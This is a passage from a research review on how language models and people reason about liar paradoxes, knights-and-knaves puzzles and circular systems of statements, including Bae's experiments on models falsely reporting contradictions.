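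Rewording can lower models' accuracy even on ordinary questions. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave two models, each with about seven billion weights, multiple-choice questions from a widely used test and reworded versions of the same questions. Accuracy was lower on the reworded versions, which Navarro Carranza took as a sign that the models had memorised some of the questions or depended on their phrasing.

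Larger models can have a related weakness. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) rewrote 350 questions in ways that should not affect the answer, for example by replacing "if p, then q" with "if not q, then not p" or by adding a double negation. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but scored only 60.3% for consistency across the rewritten versions. The questions were not paradoxes, but Curry sentences depend on "if" and liar sentences on negation or falsity, so there is reason to expect trouble with rewritten paradoxes too.

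Lee's experiment comes closest to testing rewordings of the paradoxes themselves, though its results cover all 17 cases together. Gemma chose the right label for 65% of the standard versions and 57% of the rewordings. One would expect a model that relies partly on recall to do worse on the rewordings, but with only 17 standard versions the difference could easily be chance.

A fall in accuracy on reworded paradoxes would not prove memorisation, since the new wording may be harder to understand. Rewording also leaves the correct answer the same, so a model that always answers "paradox" would pass. A good test also needs sentences that keep the famous words but change the answer. For example, "This sentence is false or snow is white" contains the whole liar sentence but is true because snow is white. A model that answers "paradox" here has recognised the words without evaluating the sentence.

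### Verdicts on the liar from larger models

None of these studies asked the leading commercial models for their verdict on the plain liar sentence. No systematic study of that question seems to exist, though one would be easy to run. There is, however, a public demonstration by Opper, a company that gives its customers access to many developers' models. According to Opper's *About the AI Roundtable*, several models first answer a question independently. In debate mode, if they disagree, each then sees the others' votes and reasons and may change its own vote.

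Visitors have posed several versions of the liar sentence, with different sets of permitted answers, to models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Sentence | Permitted answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "This statement is false" | true, false | 5 to 1 for "false", then unanimous |
| "This statement is not true" | yes, no (is it true?) | 4 to 2 for "no" |
| "I am lying" | true, false, both, meaningless | agreement on "meaningless" |

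These are single runs with slightly different groups of models, so the results are anecdotal and might differ in another run. But they show how much the permitted answers matter, because a model that can only choose between "true" and "false" may answer "false" without taking the liar for an ordinary false sentence. In Opper's *This statement is false*, GPT-5.4 voted "false" but, unlike a person who stops halfway through the reasoning, described the sentence as paradoxical "rather than an ordinary falsehood".

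Several of the models gave poor reasons for the choice, though. They argued that "true" cannot be right because it leads to a contradiction, but "false" leads to one too. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a better argument, which it credited to the logician Arthur Prior. If every statement implicitly asserts its own truth, then the liar sentence means "This statement is true and this statement is false."

The equations for consistent assignments show the effect of this rewriting. The liar's equation, *x* = 1 − *x*, has no solution when *x* must be 0 or 1. The rewritten sentence is true only if both halves are, so its equation is *x* = *x*(1 − *x*). If *x* is 1, the right-hand side is 0, so 1 fails. If *x* is 0, both sides are 0. "False" is therefore the only consistent value, which is close to Buridan's position. Since Prior's argument is in the philosophical literature, Gemini may have recalled it instead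 of working it out.

Only Claude Opus 4.6 initially voted "true", reasoning that this agrees with what the sentence says about itself. It switched to "false" after seeing the other votes. It cited both Gemini's argument and the agreement among the other models in its explanation, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to logic and how much to being outnumbered. Only the first round is useful for studying how a model handles a paradox on its own.

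In the vote on "This statement is not true", four models answered "no", even though that answer repeats what the statement says and so faces the revenge problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast voted "yes". Grok had voted "false" on the other wording, so the small change in the sentence may have changed its verdict, but one run of each wording is not enough to be sure.

A different run suggests that some models react to the familiar wording of the liar paradox. In Opper's *Is this statement false?*, the input is a question, which is neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. One model pointed this out and objected that Sonar Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had treated the question as the liar paradox. Measuring how common this mistake is would require many more inputs that resemble the paradox without being paradoxes, and many repetitions.

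### What nobody seems to have tested

The truth-teller has received even less attention than the liar. No published study appears to have checked whether models share the collapse illusion, people's tendency to judge the truth-teller true. Bae's English items include 16 truth-tellers, but the prompt includes an explanation that a statement may be underdetermined, which cues the model to a possibility people tend to overlook. A closer comparison would give models sentences like Elqayam's, such as "I am a knight and snow is white", and the same answer options people had. It would also show whether models treat the liar version differently, as people do.

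No one seems to have published a test of models on a paradox that the philosopher Stephen Yablo described in 1993. It is an endless list of sentences, each of which says that all the later ones are untrue. If the first is true, then the second and all the others are untrue. But if everything after the second is untrue, then the second is true, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any sentence in the list, so none of them can be true. But then everything after the first is untrue, which makes the first true. No sentence in the list refers to itself, even indirectly, so a model that detects paradoxes by looking for "this sentence" or a circle of references would miss this one.

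Other experiments have used paradoxes for different purposes. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gave models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as finding a married bachelor without changing what either word means. Each task ended with a request to reflect on any inner conflict it caused. The researchers were studying whether the models used introspective language, so the results do not measure how well models recognise a paradox. Even *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 review, cites a preliminary study by Bae as evidence about liar-type sentences.

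## Knights-and-knaves puzzles in people and models

Few studies have given language models single paradoxical sentences, but many have given them knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which speakers always tell the truth and which always lie. Nearly all the puzzles have exactly one solution, so experimenters can score the answers without taking a philosophical view of paradox. Many of the published scores for models are from 2024 and are now out of date, but the errors are still informative because people and models both seem to have trouble working out what follows if a speaker is lying.

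### Solving a puzzle by supposition

*Who is telling the truth*, a chapter on the psychology of knights-and-knaves reasoning, includes a puzzle with two islanders. A says, "I am a knight and B is a knight." B says, "A is a knave."

Suppose A is a knight. Then A's statement is true, so B is a knight too. B's statement is therefore also true, and B says A is a knave. This contradicts the supposition, so A is a knave.

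To settle B in the same way, suppose B is a knave. Then B's statement is false, so A is a knight, which the first step ruled out. B is therefore a knight. A quicker proof is that B says A is a knave, which the first step showed to be true, and only knights say true things.

The slower method uses only forward inferences, from whether a speaker is a knight or a knave to whether the statement is true. The quicker one includes a backward inference, from the truth of the statement to the speaker's type. Psychologists have disagreed about whether people make backward inferences.

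Since A is a knave, "I am a knight and B is a knight" is false. An "and" statement is false if either half is false, and the first half is false here, so this statement alone doesn't determine whether B is a knight. A careless solver may instead assume that both halves are false and conclude that B is a knave.

### How people solve the puzzles

Rips set out his rule-based theory in *The psychology of knights and knaves* (1989). It treats solving a puzzle as building something like a proof. To the ordinary rules for words such as "and" and "if", he added four for the island:

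- If a knight says something, conclude that it is so.
- If a knave says something, conclude that it is not so.
- If someone is not a knight, conclude that they are a knave.
- If someone is not a knave, conclude that they are a knight.

The theory predicts that a puzzle is easier when its proof is shorter and uses rules that come to mind more readily. None of the four rules lets a solver go directly from a true statement to the conclusion that its speaker is a knight, so the solver has to use the slower method for B in the puzzle above.

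Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne replied in 1990 from the standpoint of mental-model theory. They doubted that people follow every supposition to its end, since this puts a heavy load on memory. In their view, people notice how their reasoning is going and develop short cuts. As Elqayam recounts, they reanalysed Rips's data and found that people had done better on puzzles that a short cut could solve than on those that required the full chain. This supports their account, though the short-cut puzzles may also be easier for other reasons.

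In *Meta-Propositional Reasoning About the Truth or Falsity of Propositions*, Schroyens (1997) criticized both sides for proposing strategies he considered largely ad hoc additions to their theories. In a series of studies that controlled for some weaknesses in earlier work, he found little evidence for a shortcut based on backward inferences, although Byrne and Simon Handley reported such evidence the same year. He also found that people do not always search through every case, which counts against Rips's model.

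Solvers can sometimes drop a case safely. Suppose an islander says, "Either I am a knave or my friend is a knight." If the speaker is a knight, the first half is false, so the second half must be true and the friend is a knight. This solution is consistent, and someone who knows that the puzzle has only one solution can stop there without checking the case where the speaker is a knave. Stopping early is also one proposed explanation of the collapse illusion, so the illusion may come from a method that works well on ordinary puzzles.

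Rips, Johnson-Laird and Byrne all assumed that people usually begin by supposing that the first speaker tells the truth. Schroyens, Fleerackers and Maes (2010), in *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning*, connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in a conversation normally try to say only what is true. They report that the kinds of error people make on the puzzles, and which puzzles they find easy, fit this assumption.

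The supposition people start from affects how well they solve these puzzles, although in principle it should not, because a wrong supposition leads to a contradiction, which is just as informative as a correct one. In the first of three experiments in *Meta-Propositional Reasoning with Knight-Knave Problems* (1996), some participants received a hypothesis about the speakers to start from. They drew more correct conclusions than usual when the hypothesis was accurate and fewer when it was inaccurate, which suggests that some people failed to reject a wrong supposition. However, the experiment did not reproduce the results of an earlier one by Byrne and Handley.

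How hard it is to suppose that someone is lying also depends on who is speaking. In *Reasoning from Suppositions*, Byrne, Handley and Johnson-Laird (1995) asked people to suppose that speakers were lying and to draw conclusions about factual matters. Some read about friends confiding what their personalities were like, others about business rivals advertising their products or computers printing out the characteristics of their programs. People found the inferences harder when the speakers were friends. A theory based only on the logical form of the statements would not predict this. People may have to set aside an expectation of honesty before they can reason from a lie, and they presumably expect more honesty from a friend's confidences than from an advertisement.

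### Models on puzzles with three to six speakers

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, tested six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral families on 2,400 computer-generated puzzles. Each speaker makes one statement. Some statements are as simple as "I am a knight" or "B is a knave", while others combine two claims with "and", "if" or "if and only if". A puzzle in their paper has three speakers:

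- Greeny: "Pinky is a knave."
- Bluey: "I am a knight."
- Pinky: "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave."

If Pinky were a knight, Greeny would be one too, and Greeny's claim that Pinky is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. So Pinky is a knave, and Greeny, who says so, is a knight. Pinky's statement must be false. Its first half, that Greeny is a knight, is true, so its second half, that Bluey is a knave, is false, and Bluey is a knight. Bluey's remark isn't needed to solve the puzzle.

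Mondorf and Plank express a knights-and-knaves puzzle as one condition per speaker: the speaker is a knight if and only if their statement is true. If 1 stands for a knight and 0 for a knave, these conditions are the same as the equation *x* = *F*(*x*) for consistent assignments, so the puzzle is a circular system.

An answer counted as correct only if the model identified every speaker. Llama 3 70B did best overall, and several of the other models were often no better than guessing. Its results on the puzzles without "if" were as follows:

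| Number of speakers | Guessing | Llama 3 70B, puzzle only | Llama 3 70B, after eight worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% | 26% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| 6 | 2% | 10% | 20% |

The worked solutions in the last column showed the model how to reason step by step. They doubled its score on three-speaker puzzles of this type but helped much less when the statements included "if" or "if and only if". Its three-speaker scores on those puzzles rose from 32% to 33% in one set and from 29% to 37% in another.

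The scoring rule could account for nearly all of the decline in the middle column. A puzzle counts as correct only if every identity is right, so the score falls as speakers are added even if the model's reasoning gets no worse. A model that identified each speaker correctly 67% of the time, independently of the others, would get all three right in 30% of puzzles and all six right in 9%. The observed scores were 29% and 10%. This comparison is rough because the identities in a puzzle are not independent, and one wrong supposition can lead to several wrong identities.

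In the last column, by contrast, the same calculation gives an accuracy per speaker that falls from about 84% with three speakers to 71% with four, and does not fall further after that. The worked solutions seem to have given the model a method that it could carry out reliably only on the smallest puzzles.

When Mondorf and Plank replaced "knight" and "knave" with the invented words "jabba" and "tette", the models' performance hardly changed. The models were therefore not relying much on the original two words to recall solutions, although they could still have recognised the form of the puzzle.

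### Errors about lies

Mondorf and Plank also had two trained annotators look for six kinds of error in 360 responses from two Llama 3 models. The smaller model, with eight billion weights, made many kinds of error. It was often wrong about what it means for a speaker to lie, and its final answer often didn't match its reasoning. When the 70-billion-weight model was first given four worked solutions, most of its errors were wrong conclusions drawn from statements that might be false.

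Reasoning from a knave's statement requires working out what follows if the statement is false, which depends on the logical word it uses. If a knave says "B is a knight and C is a knight", at least one of B and C is a knave. If a knave says "B is a knight or C is a knight", both are knaves. If a knave says "If B is a knight, then C is a knight", then B is a knight and C is a knave, because the puzzles use the material conditional. A solver who simply reverses each part, concluding that B and C are both knaves, will get only the "or" case right.

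Reasoning from a knight's statement has no such step, which may be one reason people are drawn to assuming honesty. The annotators looked for six kinds of error in the models, including "assuming statements to be true". The larger model did suppose that speakers were lying, and its main problem was that it then made mistakes about what followed.

People and models therefore resemble each other only partly. People found it harder to reason from a friend's lie than from a business rival's, even though the experimenters had told them to suppose that the speakers were lying. They seem to have had trouble with the supposition itself, whereas the larger Llama model had trouble with logic. Giving models the stories about friends, rivals and computers would show whether they also reason less well about lies from speakers who seem trustworthy.

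Skipped cases are harder to compare between people and models. A response that gives a conclusion without considering the alternative may count as an "unjustified conclusion", another of the six kinds of error. But researchers mostly infer people's skipped cases from patterns of right and wrong answers. With models, they can read the reasoning trace, though it may not match the calculation behind the answer.

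### Reasoning models

The 2024 scores came from models that wrote little before answering unless the prompt encouraged them to. Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace by default. *Exploring the Limitations of LLMs Logical Reasoning Capabilities Using Knights and Knaves*, a master's thesis by Scholz (2025), compared two of them, OpenAI's o1-mini and o4-mini, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older, non-reasoning model. Gemini's accuracy fell by half between the simplest and the most complex puzzles. The two reasoning models did better, and their accuracy fell only slightly.

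We would expect this if writing out the cases helps. But the models also differ in training data and other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trace. Comparing the same model with and without a long trace would be a better test.

The three models are now old, and the strongest current models would probably make few errors on puzzles of this size. Six speakers allow only 64 combinations, which a model can check one at a time in writing or with a short program. Scholz's program can make harder puzzles by adding speakers or by having each statement mention more people. He notes that the puzzles are NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed solution is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every large puzzle. Tests of this kind can therefore remain difficult for some time as models improve.

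### Remembered solutions

As with the famous paradoxes, a model may answer a familiar puzzle from memory. Chulin Xie and colleagues studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) by making small changes to puzzles, altering one part of a statement or replacing the whole statement.

In one of their puzzles, Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two are of different kinds and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver's statement is therefore true, and Jacob is a knave.

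Changing one word gives a second puzzle, in which Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a *knight*. Jacob's statement still makes Oliver a knight, but Oliver's now makes Jacob a knight too. The two puzzles look almost identical and need almost the same reasoning, but have different solutions. A model that has memorized the first solution will get the second puzzle wrong, while a model that solves the first by reasoning should also solve the second.

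Xie and colleagues found signs of both memorization and reasoning in models given further training on knights-and-knaves puzzles. The models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but had trouble with slightly changed versions, which means much of their success came from memory. Yet the training also made them better at puzzles they had never seen. A high score on familiar puzzles can therefore hide a smaller but real improvement in reasoning, which only new or altered puzzles can measure.

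Researchers often generate new puzzles by computer to avoid the problem. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026) uses knights-and-knaves puzzles partly because they are unlikely to be in models' initial training data. That assumption is reasonable for any particular generated puzzle, but less so for the general pattern. The paper's prompts begin with "A very special island", as Xie and colleagues' did two years earlier, and other projects have used the same opening in between. Recent models may have seen many such puzzles with worked solutions. They could have learned a reliable method for this format, a real but perhaps narrow skill. Scholz's program also varies the names, the place and the words for the two kinds of people, which makes it harder to succeed by recognising the format.

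### Training models on the puzzles

Researchers also use the puzzles to train models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Knights-and-knaves puzzles suit this well because a computer can generate any number of them and check the answers. In early 2025, Logic-RL trained a model with seven billion weights on these puzzles and reported that the model also improved at competition mathematics.

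Later papers describe how the scoring works. In *C²GSPG* (2025), an attempt receives one of four scores, from −3 to 3, based on whether the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the required places and whether the answer is correct. The scoring checks only that the reasoning is there, so a model can get full marks for a correct answer reached through bad reasoning, although the paper describes the scoring as a way to evaluate the reasoning process as well as the conclusion. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three to seven people, and its scoring is also based only on the format and the final answer.

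A sample puzzle in *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on making such training faster, shows how this could matter. Michael says that Ethan is a knight if and only if Michael is. Zoey says that she or Ethan is a knight. Ethan says that Michael is a knave if and only if Zoey is. The solution is that all three are knights. A model that checked only whether the statements are consistent when everyone is a knight would receive the full reward without testing any case that includes a knave. In puzzles like this one, the training rewards the same shortcut that people take, though the shortcut would not earn high scores overall because most puzzles include at least one knave.

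One remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (September 2026) supervises the model's reasoning during training with a logic solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of conditions. Each islander becomes a variable that is true for a knight and false for a knave, and each statement becomes a condition on those variables, so the solver can check the logic. In principle, this kind of training could penalise a model for reversing both halves of a knave's "and" statement even when the final answer is right.

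Success after such training would also be weaker evidence that a model can handle paradoxes than it might seem. Mondorf and Plank kept only puzzles with exactly one solution, and the training puzzles also have a single correct answer. This rules out "I am a knave," the island's version of the liar sentence. A model can therefore learn to solve the puzzles without having to recognise when statements are contradictory or leave something undecided. It might also learn that a contradiction always means a supposition was wrong, which is true in these puzzles but not for the liar sentence.

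### Circularity and difficulty

A model may fail on one of these puzzles because the statements depend on one another in a circle, or merely because the puzzle is long and complicated. Bae points out that the earlier studies cannot separate these two causes, because all of their puzzles contain a circle, while their difficulty varies with the number of speakers and the form of the statements.

The circle is almost unavoidable. If every speaker talks about at least one islander, moving from each speaker to someone they mention must eventually lead back to someone already visited, because there are finitely many islanders. A puzzle without a circle needs at least one speaker who talks only about something else, such as the colour of snow. The solver can identify that speaker as a knight or knave at once and begin propagation from there.

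Adding speakers to a standard puzzle does not isolate the cause either, because it adds combinations and statements to keep track of and also changes how the statements refer to one another in circles. Without a comparison puzzle that has no circle, a lower score could result from either change.

In a similar comparison with people, Byrne and colleagues asked participants whether a supposition, such as "Ann is telling the truth and Beth is lying", was consistent with what Ann and Beth had said. In one version, Ann says that she and Beth are both telling the truth. In the other, she says that they both live in Dublin. Participants found the Dublin version easier, and it is not circular, because where people live does not depend on who is honest.

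But in the first version, the supposition and the statements are both about who is telling the truth, so it is easy to confuse what someone has said with what one is supposed to assume. In the Dublin version, they are about different things. The extra difficulty could therefore come from this confusion rather than from the circle. A better comparison would break only the circle and keep the wording and correct answers as similar as possible, as Bae did in the experiment on circular systems.

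## When models report a contradiction that is not there

Bae gave four open models circular systems of statements with exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. On average, the models wrongly called these systems inconsistent 45% of the time, compared with 14% for nearly identical systems without a circle. Bae calls this error a phantom paradox. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have between 8 and 70 billion weights, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

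### One solution out of eight

In Bae's three-speaker example, A calls B's statement true and B calls C's statement false, while C claims that A's is false and B's is true. There are eight ways to assign true or false to the three statements. The second column of the table gives the values the statements would have if the values in the first column were correct.

| Marks for A, B, C | Values that follow from what they say | Marks that disagree |
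|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | true, false, false | B and C |
| true, true, false | true, true, false | none |
| true, false, true | false, false, false | A and C |
| true, false, false | false, true, false | A and B |
| false, true, true | true, false, true | A and B |
| false, true, false | true, true, true | A and C |
| false, false, true | false, false, false | C |
| false, false, false | false, true, false | B |

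Only the second row agrees with itself, so A and B are true and C is false.

Propagation never finds this solution, because each value waits for another that is still unknown.

Guessing and correcting doesn't work either. Suppose a solver marks all three statements false, replaces the marks with the values in the second column, and repeats. The marks become false, true, false; then true, true, true; then true, false, false; and then false, true, false again, so the cycle never ends. No starting point leads to the solution except the solution itself. Bae compares such systems to the equation *x* = 2*x* − 3. The answer is 3, but repeatedly substituting 2*x* − 3 for *x* never produces it.

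Reasoning by supposition works as long as the solver finishes. Suppose A is false. Then B is false, so C is true. But C says that B is true, a contradiction. This shows only that A is not false, and supposing A is true leads to the solution. A solver who stops at the first contradiction could easily report a paradox, much as a person who stops halfway through the liar can conclude that it is false. Bae kept the models' written reasoning, so someone could count how many false reports of paradox arise this way.

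### Three versions without the circle

Bae compared the circular systems with three kinds of non-circular version. The grounded twin is the closest to the original. To build it, Bae put the statements in a random order, then replaced every reference from a statement to itself or to a later one with a constant, TRUE or FALSE, according to the system's one solution. The remaining references all point to earlier statements, so they cannot form a circle.

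With the order B, A, C, the example needs only one replacement. B refers to C, which comes later, and "C is false" is true in the solution, so the constant TRUE replaces B's statement. A and C keep their statements. Propagation then gives B as true in the first round, A as true in the second and C as false in the third, which is the same solution as before.

The constraint twin keeps the logic and drops the speakers. It treats A, B and C as bits that equal 0 or 1 and lists conditions on them, each requiring at least one of a few things to hold. In this form, the example would read:

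- A = 0 or B = 1
- A = 1 or B = 0
- B = 0 or C = 0
- B = 1 or C = 1
- A = 0 or C = 0
- B = 1 or C = 0
- A = 1 or B = 0 or C = 1

The first two conditions make A and B equal, as A's statement does. The next two make B and C differ, and the last three encode C's statement. The only solution is again A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, but no condition in the list refers to the truth of another.

Bae's third comparison addresses the possibility that circular systems are simply strange text. Models sometimes do worse on text with high perplexity, meaning text they assign a low probability. Bae prepared 13 grounded versions of each system that differ only in the speakers' names, which range from single letters to random strings. For each model, a program picked the version closest to the circular system in perplexity and length. It found a close enough match for most systems with three of the models, but for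 few with Qwen.

### The experiment

Bae generated 144 circular systems of four, five or six statements, each with a question about one of its statements. The correct answer is TRUE if the statement is true in every consistent assignment of truth values, FALSE if it is false in every one, UNDERDETERMINED if it is true in some and false in others, and INCONSISTENT if no consistent assignment exists. Each answer is correct for 36 of the systems.

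The main comparisons use the 56 systems that have exactly one consistent assignment. In one of them, A says that B is true, and B says that either A is true or C is false, but not both. C says that B is false and that D is true, and D says that C or A is true. The question is whether D is true. The correct answer is yes, because the only consistent assignment makes A and B false and C and D true. The constraint twin of this system has 14 conditions.

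Each circular system and its grounded twin appear in two wordings, one about utterances that are true or false and one about registers that are on or off. The prompt defines the four answers and tells the model to consider all assignments.

The idea came from a small pilot, in which the same models answered INCONSISTENT 10 times out of 16 for circular systems with one solution and 3 times out of 16 for their grounded twins. Bae then fixed the main behavioural tests before collecting any answers to the new systems, which makes it much less likely that the result is a pattern found by searching through the data.

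The next table gives the percentage of each model's answers that were INCONSISTENT and the percentage that were correct. An answer without a readable label counts as neither.

| Model | INCONSISTENT: circular | INCONSISTENT: grounded twin | INCONSISTENT: constraint twin | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded twin | Correct: constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 71 | 13 |
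| Llama 3.2 11B | 55 | 44 | 23 | 16 | 38 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 83 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 1 | 5 | 64 | 98 | 30 |
| Average | 45 | 14 | 9 | 32 | 72 | 18 |

On average, the models answered INCONSISTENT 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for their grounded twins (95% CI 25.9 to 36.2). The difference was 36.4 points relative to the constraint twins and 37.1 points relative to the perplexity-matched controls.

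These differences are far too large to be chance. If removing the circle had no effect, a system would be as likely to get more INCONSISTENT answers than its twin as to get fewer. Bae's program therefore gave each system's difference a random sign and recalculated the average. It repeated this 100,000 times and never got an average as large as the real one.

The models varied widely around this average, though. The difference between circular systems and their grounded twins was 57 points for Gemma and 44 for the larger Llama, but only 12 for the smaller Llama and for Qwen. The confidence interval for the smaller Llama runs from just below zero to 24 points, so that model may have had no such tendency.

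### More mistakes or different mistakes

A model that makes more mistakes will usually give every wrong answer more often, including INCONSISTENT. Circular systems are harder than their grounded twins, so this could explain some of the difference.

This may be the full explanation for Llama 3.2 11B. The model gave wrong or unreadable answers more often to circular systems than to their grounded twins, but INCONSISTENT made up a similar share of those answers in both cases (66% for circular systems and 70% for grounded twins).

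INCONSISTENT made up only 15% of Gemma's failures on grounded twins but 74% of its failures on circular systems. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 47% to 74%, although the first figure comes from only 19 failures. Qwen failed on just two grounded twins, too few to compare. Bae warns that comparing these shares does not properly correct for difficulty, because a model may get different systems wrong in the two versions. Still, a general increase in mistakes would not easily explain a shift as large as Gemma's.

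The grounded twins are also much easier than they look. In 21 of the 56, the statement being evaluated mentions only constants, so a model can work out its value without considering any other statement. In six more, a single constant determines its value. Replacing the references therefore removes the circularity and, in about half of the systems, nearly all of the reasoning needed.

The constraint twins, which are harder than the circular systems, test whether difficulty alone makes models report contradictions. The models answered only 18% of them correctly, less than the 25% expected from random guessing among the four labels. Their most common mistake was to answer UNDERDETERMINED. The twins drew the fewest INCONSISTENT answers, so difficulty alone does not explain why models report contradictions.

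### A bias in the constraint twins

That argument is weaker because models seem less likely to answer INCONSISTENT to a list of conditions than to a set of statements. When Bae restated the 36 circular systems that have no solution as lists of conditions, the share of INCONSISTENT answers fell from 64% to 16%, although INCONSISTENT was the correct answer. Bae also included eight ordinary constraint problems that had no solution and involved no speakers or circularity. Qwen recognised three of them as inconsistent, and the other models recognised none.

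Other models have the same bias. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave 12 models long lists of conditions, each offering three alternatives, and asked whether any assignment of values to the variables met them all. In their first experiment, with 75 variables, most of the models nearly always said yes, even when the lists were so long that almost none had a solution. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o1 were among the few exceptions.

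So models may rarely answer INCONSISTENT on the constraint twins because they rarely give that answer to lists of conditions, whatever the logic. The comparison still shows that a model can find a problem very hard without reporting a contradiction. It doesn't rule out that difficulty leads models to report one when the problem consists of statements about other statements.

A fairer control would keep the speakers but replace the circle with chains of references long enough that models got only about a third of the answers right. If models rarely answered INCONSISTENT on these chains, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the false reports of contradiction.

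The bias also makes restating a problem less useful in practice. Company policies, technical specifications and laws often contain rules that refer to one another, and a model checking them might report a conflict that isn't there. Turning the rules into conditions would make such false alarms rarer, but in Bae's experiment it also made the models less accurate, and they missed most of the real contradictions. Bae recommends passing the conditions to a solver, a program built for such problems, instead of relying on the model alone.

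### Strange text and the word "true"

The perplexity-matched controls add less evidence than the 37.1-point difference suggests. Every model assigned the circular systems a higher probability per token than their grounded twins, perhaps because "the constant TRUE" is an odd thing for a speaker to say. This already counts against the idea that models have trouble with circular systems because the text is unusual.

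Bae's program chose the ordinary grounded twin as the closest match in 159 of 171 cases, so the third comparison mostly repeats the first on fewer systems. The difference is larger in the third comparison than in the first mainly because Qwen, which rarely reported phantom paradoxes, had a match for only 12 of the 56 systems.

Familiar wording cannot explain the difference between circular systems and grounded twins. Models have read a great deal about the liar, so statements calling each other true and false might remind them of it and prompt the answer "paradox". But the difference was 29.9 points with true and false utterances and 32.1 points with on and off registers.

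Bae describes the trigger as circular truth dependence. The results for registers suggest a broader trigger, since registers are on or off, not true or false. Models may react the same way whenever several things are defined in terms of one another. A simple test would use spreadsheet cells or job titles.

### Circles that settle

Every circular system in the main experiment is also ungrounded, meaning that propagation never settles the answer. The results therefore cannot show whether models react to the circularity or to the ungroundedness. Bae favours ungroundedness as the explanation.

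Sentences can refer to each other in a circle and still get truth values from outside facts, as Dean's and Nixon's remarks do in Kripke's example. In a smaller example, A says "B is true or snow is white" and B says "A is false". Snow is white, so A is true in the first round and B is false in the second. If Bae is right, models should have little trouble with such systems, but if circular reference itself causes the errors, they should report nonexistent paradoxes here too.

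Bae's only evidence on this comes from the English items, which include 16 pairs of self-referential sentences. Both sentences in a pair have the same truth value, but only one is grounded. Half of the ungrounded sentences say that they are both true and false, which is Prior's reading of the liar, and the only consistent value for them is false. The other half say that they are either true or false, like Kripke's sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true", and the only consistent value for them is true.

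The four models answered INCONSISTENT 23.4 percentage points more often for the ungrounded sentences than for the grounded ones (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 32.8). Most of the difference came from the false sentences. The models gave this answer 19 times out of 32 for the grounded false sentences and, calculating from the reported difference, 31 times out of 32 for the ungrounded ones. For the true sentences, the difference was three answers out of 32, all from Llama 3.2 11B.

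This supports Bae's explanation only weakly. A sentence that calls itself both true and false contradicts itself, so "inconsistent" describes it fairly in everyday English. The prompt defines the word as having no consistent assignment, but a model could easily confuse the two meanings. Even Qwen, which made no mistakes on the grounded sentences, called all eight of the ungrounded false ones INCONSISTENT. Bae acknowledges this problem and treats the English items only as additional evidence.

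The grounded false sentences also count against the claim that self-reference is harmless when propagation settles the sentence's truth value. Their values settle in the first round, but Gemma called all eight INCONSISTENT, Llama 3.3 70B called six INCONSISTENT, and Llama 3.2 11B called five INCONSISTENT.

For 15 of the 56 circular systems in the main experiment, unlike in the three-speaker example, guessing and correcting reaches the solution from any starting point. If models worked roughly this way, they should have done much better on those 15. They answered INCONSISTENT for 41% of them, compared with 47% of the other circular systems and 14% of the grounded twins. Bae thought of this comparison after seeing the results, and 15 systems are not many, but models seem to have done nearly as badly on them as on the other circular systems.

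### Telling real paradoxes from phantom ones

The models distinguished real from phantom paradoxes to some extent, answering INCONSISTENT to 64% of the circular systems with no solution and 43% of those with at least one. The 43% figure covers 108 systems, 52 of which have several solutions, and ranges from 9% for Qwen to 60% for Gemma. The models answered INCONSISTENT to 16% of the grounded versions of the same 108 systems.

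Part of the 21-point gap could come from other differences between the unsolvable and solvable systems. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking a list of conditions with no solution and making one small change that gives it a solution. They count a pair as correct only if the model is right about both lists. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50% on the individual lists but zero on the pairs.

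The same trick works with circular statements. In Bae's three-speaker example, suppose A says "B is false" instead of "B is true". A and B now have opposite values, so C's statement, "A is false and B is true", has the same value as B. But B says that C is false, so B is true if and only if it is false. Changing one word has turned a system with one solution into a real paradox, and a model that responds only to the circularity will give both versions the same answer.

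Zhang and colleagues found that the models did well on the pairs with a handful of variables but much worse as the number grew. With 25 variables, GPT-5 got both lists right in 79% of pairs, while models not trained to reason at length typically did so in less than 20%. Bae's systems have at most six statements, so size alone should not be a serious obstacle for a strong reasoning model.

### How stable the answers are

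Bae set the models to always choose the most probable next token, which should make their answers repeatable. But when Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time, instead of in the original batches of 16 or 32, only 175 final labels stayed the same. Gemma repeated 54 of its 64 answers, while Llama 3.3 70B repeated only 37.

Bae attributes the changes to batching. Processing prompts together can slightly alter the rounding in a model's calculations, and if this changes a single token, the rest of the reasoning may change too.

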